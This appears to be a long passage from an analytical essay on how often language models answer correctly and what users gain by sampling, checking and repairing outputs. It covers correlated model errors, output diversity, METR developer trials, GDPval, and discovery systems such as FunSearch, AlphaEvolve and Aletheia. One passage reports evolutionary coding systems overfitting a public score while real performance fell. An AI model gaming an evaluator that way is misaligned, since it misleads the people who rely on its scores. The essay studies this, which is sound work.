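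Comparing agreement with random choice exaggerates how alike two models are, because some wrong options tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, with five answers to each, and for each pair of models they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is the expected level of agreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs averaged about 0.14. That is much lower than 60%, although the two measures are not directly comparable, because the newer one also counts cases in which only one model is wrong. The correction matters when judging whether two particular models are unusually similar, but a majority vote still fails on a tempting wrong answer, whatever makes it tempting.

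Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which models fail differently. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Differences in the meaning of these answers did not predict shared mistakes on the benchmarks, but a measure based on file compression did better. Texts that share patterns compress well together, and the measure removes any similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often. Shared mistakes fell from 0.167 in the most similar fifth of model pairs to 0.086 in the least similar fifth. Even the least similar models made some of the same mistakes, and they did not test whether combining these models gives better results.

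Some apparent patterns of shared failure come from how researchers run their tests. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together, which could indicate a shared gap in knowledge. In twelve experiments with single models, no such groups appeared when every answer had its own random seed, the number that starts the random choice of words. They did appear when all the questions in a round shared a seed or the same worked examples. The test could have missed small groups.

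Ali then gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions, rearranging the options so that the right answer appeared under each of the four letters. Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern in the results depended on the letter rather than the content of the question. It came largely from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies to the original questions. When Ali counted a question as solved only if a model got it right in all four positions, only a marginal pattern remained, and it was mostly linked to a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

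These results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, who measured whether models choose the same wrong answer to a single question. They also show that failures on many related questions are weak evidence of missing knowledge unless the tester has ruled out shared seeds and letter preferences. A developer who thinks a model is ignorant of a subject, when it merely prefers to answer "A", would underestimate what the model can do when a user asks a question without listing answer options.

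Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which is the highest in this literature and the hardest to interpret. It hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster.

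That conclusion is too strong, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes, which makes the errors correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two people each pick every forecast independently at random between 0 and 1. The variance is then 1/4 for the outcomes and 1/12 for each person's forecasts, so the correlation between the two people's errors is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

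The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this bias, and filtering would not help either, since nobody can recognise the right forecast before the event.

### Many answers, few ideas

Repeated attempts can also be too similar when there is no single right answer, as with a slogan, a research idea or a design. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored how similar they were in meaning. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models was 0.71 to 0.82, and two models from the same developer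 once produced an identical motto.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models to write a metaphor about time. They describe the responses as forming two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found many rare ideas and one dominant one, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of responses. Among responses that offered a single metaphor, it appeared in 85%, so a user who wanted anything else would need about seven attempts on average. That is tedious but possible, whereas a model that could produce only rivers and weavers would never give a third idea, however many times the user tried.

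They also object that two responses can have a similarity above 0.8 without containing the same idea. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas scored above 0.8 because they answered the same prompt in a similar style. The original responses still did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human comparison, so we don't know how much of the sameness is peculiar to AI.

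Training is one cause of the sameness. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant in several stages, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the variety of the model's answers after each one. A version trained to reason step by step lost most of its variety when it was trained on sample answers, while a version trained to follow instructions lost most when it was trained on which of two answers people prefer.

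Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, also affected the versions differently. On a set of school mathematics problems, it removed 37% of the original variety from the instruction-following version, which settled on the most common correct method. It increased variety in the reasoning version on most tasks. A third version, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the raw model, typically kept 94% of the original variety.

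A model can therefore lose variety as a side effect of becoming more accurate, and restoring that variety can lower quality. Raising a model's temperature setting makes it choose unlikely words more often, which gives more varied answers, but Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

Users can also reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five new ways, for example by telling the model to avoid whatever most models would write. Among the responses the researchers could classify, the most effective wordings cut the share using the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas did not clearly increase, and the share of unclassifiable responses roughly doubled. The researchers did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

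Whether variety is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how many answers the user can check. Suppose a different setting gives the earlier model, which had a 10% chance of a correct answer per attempt on half the tasks and none on the rest, a 4% chance on every task. Its average score falls from 5% to 4%, so the new setting looks worse on a test with one attempt per task. At ten attempts, coverage is about 33% with either setting. At fifty, it is just under 50% with the original setting and 87% with the new one.

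## Correcting a nearly right answer instead of waiting for a right one

So far the user has thrown away every answer that fails the check, but some of those answers may be nearly right. If one of the programmer's date functions handles every format and fails only on the 29th of February, she might correct it in five minutes.

A near miss is a wrong output that a small correction would make right. Repairing one demands more of the user than selecting a correct answer, which only requires judging whether each answer is right. A user who can do that may still be unable to repair a near miss, because they have to find the flaw, know what should replace it, and make the change without breaking anything else.

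### Why a near miss and nonsense both score zero

Most of the tests described so far mark each output as right or wrong. The function that fails only on the 29th of February gets zero, and so does a function that fails on every date. Marking this way is easy and consistent because nobody has to decide how much a flaw matters. It also suits software that runs unattended, where one error can cause a failure.

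However, counting only fully right answers hides a difference that matters to anyone who can make corrections. For example, two models could each be fully right 2% of the time on every task, with near misses making up 40% of the first model's outputs while all of the second model's wrong outputs are nonsense. Both would score 2% and have the same coverage at any number of attempts, but only the first would give the user anything to repair.

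### Waiting compared with fixing

Suppose an accountant asks the first model for a spreadsheet that forecasts a company's cash. He needs ten minutes to check a spreadsheet and an hour to fix a nearly correct one. If he waits for a fully correct spreadsheet, he checks 50 on average, which takes 500 minutes. If he stops at the first nearly correct one, he checks 2.5 on average and spends an hour fixing the last, for a total of about 85 minutes.

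As before, p is the per-attempt accuracy and V the time per check. Let m be the share of outputs that are near misses and F the time per fix. Leaving out the time to get each output, the averages are

selection = V / p

repair = V / m + F

Repairing a nearly right answer is quicker than waiting for a right one when the time to fix it, F, is less than V × (1/p − 1/m). In the example, this limit is 475 minutes, or nearly eight hours.

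The comparison depends heavily on how long a check takes:

| Time per check | Waiting for a correct output | Fixing the first near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 seconds | 1 hour |
| 1 minute | 50 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 500 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1,500 minutes | 135 minutes |

At these rates of correct and nearly right answers, if a fix takes an hour, repair saves time only when each check takes longer than about 76 seconds. Someone with a fast automatic test should usually ask again instead. Repair also saves less time as the model improves. If the accountant's model were fully right 12% of the time, waiting for a right answer would take him about 83 minutes, slightly less than fixing a nearly right one.

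Either method also has to beat working without the model. Expertise makes fixing faster, but it makes starting from scratch faster too.

### Hidden flaws and fixes that break something else

The 85-minute total is right only if the accountant finds the flaw and his fix works. Checking the corrected spreadsheet takes another ten minutes, which brings the total to 95. If his fixes work half the time, and he starts again with a new spreadsheet after each failure, the average doubles to 190 minutes. If they work one time in ten, the average is 950 minutes, almost twice as long as waiting for a correct spreadsheet. Repair is faster than waiting only if more than 19% of his fixes work.

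Flaws can also interact. Changing one formula in a spreadsheet changes every cell that depends on it, so a fix may create new errors. Suppose each fix creates b new flaws on average, and each of those needs another hour of fixing and another ten-minute check. The expected total is then

25 + 70 / (1 − b) minutes

The expected time is 165 minutes if b, the average number of new flaws each fix creates, is 0.5, and 725 minutes if b is 0.9. If b is 1, the expected time is infinite, so the accountant should ask for another spreadsheet.

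He may also miss some flaws. If he has a 90% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, a spreadsheet with one flaw ends up correct 90% of the time and a spreadsheet with five flaws only 59% of the time. Missed flaws also limit the reliability of selection, because some wrong answers pass the check. But repair often starts with a worse answer, since one with a known error is more likely than an untested one to contain others.

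### Repair by language models

The best evidence on repair comes from programming, because tests can show whether a correction worked. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied three models that are now obsolete. When a program failed its tests, a model received the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a corrected version. The researchers counted each correction as an attempt, so repair was useful only if it worked better than writing the same number of programs from scratch.

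Having a model correct its programs often worked no better than having it write new ones. On 300 programming puzzles, when GPT-4 wrote ten programs and then one correction of each, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 new programs. When it wrote two programs and ten corrections of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of writing 22 new programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a more varied set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is close to correct.

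GPT-4 was particularly poor at finding the flaws in its own programs. In another experiment, 16 people explained what was wrong with 40 of its failed programs, and GPT-4 wrote new versions based on their explanations. The new versions passed all the tests 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. On the hardest problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be inaccurate, compared with 7 of the people's 80.

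Only two of the participants' explanations contained substantial code. A skilled user may therefore be able to fix an answer by saying where it goes wrong and letting the model rewrite it, which could make F much smaller. Olausson and colleagues didn't record how long the explanations took, but participants wrote an average of five each in a study meant to take about an hour, which suggests roughly ten minutes per explanation.

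A newer experiment also separates finding an error from correcting it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. The model could look up individual lines in the companies' accounts. In the main comparison, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors it missed were all in reviews where it never looked up such a line.

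How much it checked depended on what it was told about the drafts. When it was correctly told that 30% of the drafts contained an error, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told 3%, a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of all briefs. These errors were easy to fix, since each draft had at most one planted error and the right figure was available to copy. An error in the structure of a spreadsheet would usually be harder to fix, even once found.

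### How much work a failed answer can save

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to fix a model's work. METR's researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, and its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions and judged that none was ready to use, so a user who waited for a finished one could have waited a very long time.

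The researchers estimated that fixing a submission would take a person 42 minutes on average. The human developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the tasks themselves. The four submissions that passed the tests needed about 26 minutes each, which implies about 48 minutes each for the 11 that failed. Even code that scored zero might therefore have saved a developer half an hour, minus the time to review it.

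These figures probably make repair look easier than it was. Comparing each submission with the finished human version helped the researchers see what was wrong, and they describe their estimates as very rough. Every submission also had at least three of the five kinds of problem they looked for, which included faulty core logic, missing tests and missing documentation. Missing documentation is easy to notice, and adding it is unlikely to break anything, but faulty logic can affect the rest of the program.

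Whether a model appears useful can depend on how much work it is assumed to take to fix its drafts. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on professional tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's draft. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long the work would take if the expert discarded every draft that wasn't better than a human professional's.

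GPT-4o's drafts were better 12.5% of the time, so waiting for a better one would take about 880 minutes, more than twice as long as working without the model. GPT-5's drafts were better 39% of the time, and an expert who waited for a better one would work 1.39 times as fast as an expert without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this calculation understates how much the models help, because a real user would improve the request after each failure.

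It also treats every rejected draft as worthless. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic.

Lijo shows that an expert who asks GPT-5 for a single draft works 1.12 times as fast as without the model if an inadequate draft means starting over, and 3.56 times as fast if fixing it takes no time. The actual speedup depends on how long fixing takes, which *GDPval* did not measure.

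By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o slows the expert down if the expert gets one draft per task and redoes the whole task whenever that draft loses. If the expert fixes the losing drafts instead, GPT-4o saves time overall as long as the average fix takes less than about 336 minutes, five-sixths of the time for the whole task. A model that loses to a professional seven times in eight could therefore still be worth using.

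### Trials with experienced developers

Checking and fixing a model's work might take an expert more time than the model saves. The best-known evidence on this question is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

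Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. In screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, reviewing and cleaning up AI outputs took about 9% of their time. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. Without those minutes, the task would still take 108, so the recorded reviewing and cleaning cannot explain the whole slowdown. The developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting and sitting idle. The 9% may leave out some of the time lost to bad suggestions, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

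These developers knew their projects so well that starting from scratch was often quick. The slowdown seemed to be larger on tasks they had more experience with, though the trial was too small to be sure. They also knew things that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for older versions of the software to work. One developer said of a large change that the AI "introduced as many errors as it fixed". That corresponds to b = 1 in the accountant's formula, which makes the expected repair time infinite.

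The trial shows that using a model can take experts more time than it saves, and that they may not notice. It doesn't isolate the effect of repair. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so part of the loss came from using it on the wrong tasks.

The average also shows little about individual tasks, because developers did each one only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo reanalysed the data and calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. A statistical method better suited to so few developers also gives a slightly wider interval for the slowdown, which just includes zero.

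METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The raw figures from METR (2026) cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

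Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. This excluded many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the raw figures. The first trial's slowdown is a poor guide to how much newer models help the same kind of expert.

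Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but they may misjudge the effect. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made their work twice as valuable in March, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been about their own speed.

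In a firm, colleagues do some of the work of fixing AI output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 firms. When firms adopted AI agents, their programmers' coding productivity rose, but code reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. A study that timed only the programmers would overstate the gain to the firm. Someone working alone has to do the reviewing too.

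### Measuring how wrong an answer is

Even the strongest models produce work that falls short of a professional standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. That result doesn't distinguish work that needs ten minutes of editing from work that needs a complete rewrite.

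Partial credit is one way to tell these cases apart. METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected good human work. They also gave a reason for each rejection and rated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%.

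Some of the work the maintainers rejected was nearly finished. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, but rated about 85% of them at least 80% complete. The AI's success rate was about 35 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by automatic tests. Counting changes that were more than 80% complete as successes reduced this gap to about 24 points, so some of the AI's rejected changes were near misses, but many others needed more work.

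The percentage of an answer that is correct can mislead, because the missing part may be the hardest, as when a proof lacks only its one difficult step. The reason an answer was rejected can be more informative, since untidy code is usually easier to fix than a change that breaks other parts of the program.

A tester could also measure how close an answer is to correct by counting the edits it needs, but this count can be a poor guide to how long the fix takes, especially when flaws are hidden. Correcting one wrong sign in a program takes a single edit, but finding it might take a day, whereas search-and-replace can correct 200 misspellings of a name in seconds. Counting edits against only one reference answer also penalises good solutions that take a different approach.

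The time a person needs to fix an answer is closer to what the user cares about. To measure it fairly, testers would have to withhold the correct answer so that the time includes finding the flaw. They could randomly assign people with similar skills to start either from the model's output or from scratch, then check the finished work for remaining errors. This costs much more than running automatic tests, and the results apply only to people with similar skills and tools.

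METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with some of these features. Participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Because the pilot measured the program's running time, partial progress counted. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

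Testers should report the spread of fixing times as well as the average. Suppose half of the accountant's near misses take 20 minutes to fix and the other half take 100. The average is still an hour, so finding and fixing the first near miss still takes about 85 minutes on average. But if he can recognise the easy ones during his ten-minute check, he can wait for one and finish in about 70 minutes.

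## Discovery systems that pair a language model with an automatic evaluator

When a computer checks the answers, a user can tolerate far more wrong ones than a person could read. Several research groups have built discovery systems on this principle. A language model proposes many candidate solutions and a program scores each one. The system then uses the best candidates as starting material for the next round and discards most of the others.

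### FunSearch, step by step

The best-known early system is Google DeepMind's FunSearch. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Such a collection is called a cap set, and three different points lie on a line when they add up to a multiple of three in every coordinate. The card game SET is the case n = 4. It has 81 cards, and at most 20 can be dealt without three of them forming a "set". With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be.

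Checking a proposed cap set is easy. Any two points form a line with exactly one other point, so a computer can check a set of 512 points by looking up that other point for each of the 130,816 pairs.

FunSearch works as follows:

1. The user writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns a score. The user also writes a skeleton, which is a program with one short function left open. The skeleton for cap sets adds points one at a time and skips any point that would complete a line. The open function decides which points to try first.
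2. The system picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring short ones with high scores. It shows them to the language model, worse one first, and asks for the next version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version. It discards programs that exceed the time or memory limit or produce invalid output, and scores the others by the size of the cap set they build.
4. The scored program goes into the database, which consists of separate groups called islands. Every four hours the system empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the surviving islands. This lets several lines of search develop separately, so that they don't all get stuck in the same place.
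5. The system returns to step 2.

For FunSearch, the researchers chose Codey, a Google coding model, because it was faster than models that wrote better code. They needed around a million samples to get their results. Heaven reports in *Google DeepMind's FunSearch model cracks the unsolved cap set problem* that they had to throw away most of the output because it was useless.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496, but only four of 140 runs found a set that large. The coverage formula applies to whole runs as well as to single answers. At that success rate, a user would need 24 runs for a 50% chance of finding a 512-point set and 104 runs for a 95% chance.

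FunSearch produced other results more reliably. One task was to write a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when each item must be placed as soon as it arrives. In all ten runs, FunSearch found a better rule than the two most commonly used. On the largest simulated dataset, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the better of the two standard rules.

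### What the loop adds to repeated sampling

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of the system with parts removed. The task was to find a certain large "admissible set", an object that mathematicians use to build large cap sets from small ones. Two of five runs with the full system found it, which took about two million programs. None of five runs found it when every program came from the starting prompt, with no earlier programs to build on.

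Two out of five against none is weak evidence, but the runs without feedback also scored much lower on average. When random edits to the code replaced the language model, the search stalled well short of the target, even after more than 50 million programs. StarCoder, an open model that did slightly worse than Codey, never found the full set in five runs, but the sets it did find still beat the previous record.

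Coverage counts only independent attempts, and in these comparisons a very large number of them failed where a search that built on partial successes worked. A developer who tests a model by sampling could therefore measure coverage carefully and still underestimate what the model can contribute. But the random edits show that a good evaluator could not make up for a generator with no useful ideas.

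FunSearch shows that a process can produce reliable output even when its generator is usually wrong. This reliability comes from the evaluator and the skeleton. If the model writes a useless function, the skeleton still builds a valid but small cap set, so a bad suggestion wastes some computing time but cannot produce a false record.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, kept the loop and changed most of the parts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

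| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on specialised chips in parallel |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None | Better results |

Slower tests are practical when the system needs fewer candidates. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. To avoid wasting that time, the user can set up a series of increasingly hard tests, so that a candidate reaches the slower ones only if it does well on the faster ones.

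The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass.

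Newer systems give the model more control. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the model in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve returns one piece of code per request, whereas a coding agent can run and debug its code before submitting it. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), some systems now let such an agent control the search, and others, including TTT-Discover, retrain the model on the problem during the search.

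Google DeepMind's most recent work adds formal proof. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, used teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) reports that the agents ran on Gemini 4 and proved their algorithms correct in Lean.

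The search software is now easy to get. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, announced in 2026 that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve. The evaluator is harder to get, and the user normally has to supply it.

### Writing an evaluator that matches the goal

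An expert can take a long time to state a goal precisely enough for a program to score it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who worked with AlphaEvolve for many months to find out which unstated constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

If the evaluator doesn't quite match the goal, the search can find programs that score well without meeting the goal. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems, which produced 10,672 different programs. Some of the tasks came from programming contests that have a public score and a separate, private set of tests for the final ranking. Rescoring the best programs on the private tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. Their public scores had improved while their real performance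 had not. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found that much of the search was wasted. Each run had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only six revisions from the starting program in mathematics and four in the programming contests. Most of the other rounds went into branches that led nowhere. About 30% of the lines of code added during the search were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. An automatic evaluator makes this waste tolerable because people don't have to read the failed programs.

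### From 700 open problems to four new solutions

Many problems have no exact evaluator, so people have to do the final checking. Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős problems provides unusually complete figures on this. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left more than a thousand conjectures and questions, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 run of a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a second AI component judged whether they looked correct.

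| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers left after a quick check by mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the area | 27 |
| Answers that solved the intended problem, according to specialists | 13 |
| Solutions not already in the literature | 4 |

The AI verifier saved the mathematicians from reading 488 answers, but most of the 212 it passed were wrong. The team found 12 of them too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, which often made the problem trivial.

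The team spent more time finding out whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published it than judging whether it was correct. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and others found earlier ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists five of the 13 answers as new and eight as known, while the paper's February revision lists four and nine. Aletheia produced five of the 13 answers by locating a published solution, so 13 out of 700 doesn't measure how often it could prove open conjectures.

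Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four new solutions would merit a research paper on its own, and that the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Models have since gone well beyond this. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026. But failed attempts are still expensive. In Adamczewski and Bloom's own Lean test, the best model's two solutions cost up to about $10,000 each, including the failures.

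AI verifiers can also do much better than Aletheia's. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for research problems and checks them with a verifier based on GPT-5.5. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs from 18 research projects, and specialists confirmed all 17. Again, the generator usually failed but the accepted output was reliable, this time without an exact evaluator. The sample is small, though. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, there would be a 5% chance that all 17 were correct.

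### What a perfect checker leaves to people

A formal checker such as Lean could have done only part of the mathematicians' work in the Erdős study. If Aletheia had been able to write its arguments in Lean, the checker could have removed the 137 flawed answers, but it would have accepted the 50 that answered the wrong question. Lean confirmed an AI system's proof of Erdős problem 728, for example, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that the problem's published wording was vague and Erdős's intended meaning unclear.

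Searching through many problems makes this worse. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built from conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, warns that a conjecture mistranslated into formal language is probably easier to settle than the real one. Mistranslated conjectures will therefore make up a larger share of the problems a system solves than of the problems it attempts.

Li and colleagues proved, in the theorem described earlier, that even a perfect checker can't pick out the valuable statements. Suppose two mathematicians agree on what is provable but disagree on what is worth proving. The checker returns the same result for every statement, whichever of them is right. A generator given the same examples of valuable work will therefore produce the same output in both cases, however often it uses the checker.

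The checker is still useful. A generator that outputs every statement the checker accepts will cover everything valuable without asserting anything false. Li and colleagues prove that no generator can guarantee this in general without a checker. The drawback is that the generator also outputs an endless supply of true but worthless statements, so its errors are trivial instead of false.

The same reasoning explains the earlier limits of 20% and 80% for a literature that contains 40% of all valuable statements. Suppose the other 60% are of a kind that nobody has published. The literature doesn't show whether statements of that kind are valuable. If the generator may produce only finitely many worthless statements, it eventually has to keep to the published kind. In the worst case, human authors publish those statements as fast as the generator produces them, so it reaches only half of them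 first, which is 20% of all valuable statements. If it keeps producing statements of the unpublished kind now and then, it eventually covers the other 60% as well, for a total of 80%.

So people have to judge what is worth having, either by giving examples or by assessing particular results. In the Erdős study, they also had to say what the question meant.

### From discovery to misuse

Discovery systems show that a model that is usually wrong can still contribute to a reliable result, but they don't show that such a model would help somebody cause harm. FunSearch's evaluator was exact and could check millions of programs at very little cost. The researchers estimate that repeating the two-million-program experiment would cost $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program, including the language model. Many harmful goals have no comparable test. A fraudster, for instance, can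 find out whether a lie will convince a particular person only by trying it on that person, and usually gets only one try.

Software is the closest match to the discovery systems. Running a program often shows within seconds whether it does what the user wants, and the user can then reset the test machine and try again. If someone can test a harmful goal this way, a model's low score per attempt is weak evidence of safety. But the test machine may differ from the real target, so a program that works in testing can still fail on the target, much as ShinkaEvolve's program did well on the public score and badly on the private tests.

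Laboratory work is much further from the conditions in which these systems succeed, and Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. Suppose a company wants a better glue, each test takes a week, and its laboratory can run ten tests at a time. Testing two million candidates, as FunSearch did, would take about 3,800 years. Testing 5,000, which is closer to the number AlphaEvolve needs, would still take almost ten. Beginners would also spoil more tests, for instance by preparing the surface badly, so they would learn less than experts from the same number of tests.

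Another obstacle is finding a score that shows partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the evaluator measures degrees of improvement. For example, a cap set of 480 points scores higher than one of 450, so the search can build on it. If a project gives no sign of progress until it works or fails as a whole, the search has nothing to build on, and the user is left with repeated sampling.

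Filtering may still help with physical tasks. Published systems have already gone from needing millions of candidates to needing thousands, and a computer simulation can replace some experiments, although the search may then exploit errors in the simulation. If an engineer at the glue company could reject 95% of the 5,000 candidates by reading them, without losing the good ones, the remaining 250 tests would take about six months. Somebody with a practical aim also usually needs far less than a mathematical record, since an ordinary result that already exists elsewhere may be enough.

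The theorem about value offers little protection against misuse either, because it limits systems that have to work out for themselves which true statements matter. A person who intends a particular harm has already decided what they want, though they would still need a way to tell whether an answer achieves it.

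## How much a user who can check the answers gains

People who can recognise a correct answer can often produce it themselves, so a model's answers may save them very little effort. For example, an accountant who can spot a bad spreadsheet could probably have built a good one. This is the strongest objection to the third premise, that sampling and checking take less effort than getting the answer another way. If the objection always held, filtering would help only people who could manage without it.

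The objection holds only for users who could produce the answers they can check, and who would gain little from having the model produce them instead.

### Three users of one model

Suppose a model gives a fully correct answer one time in five, and getting each answer takes almost no time.

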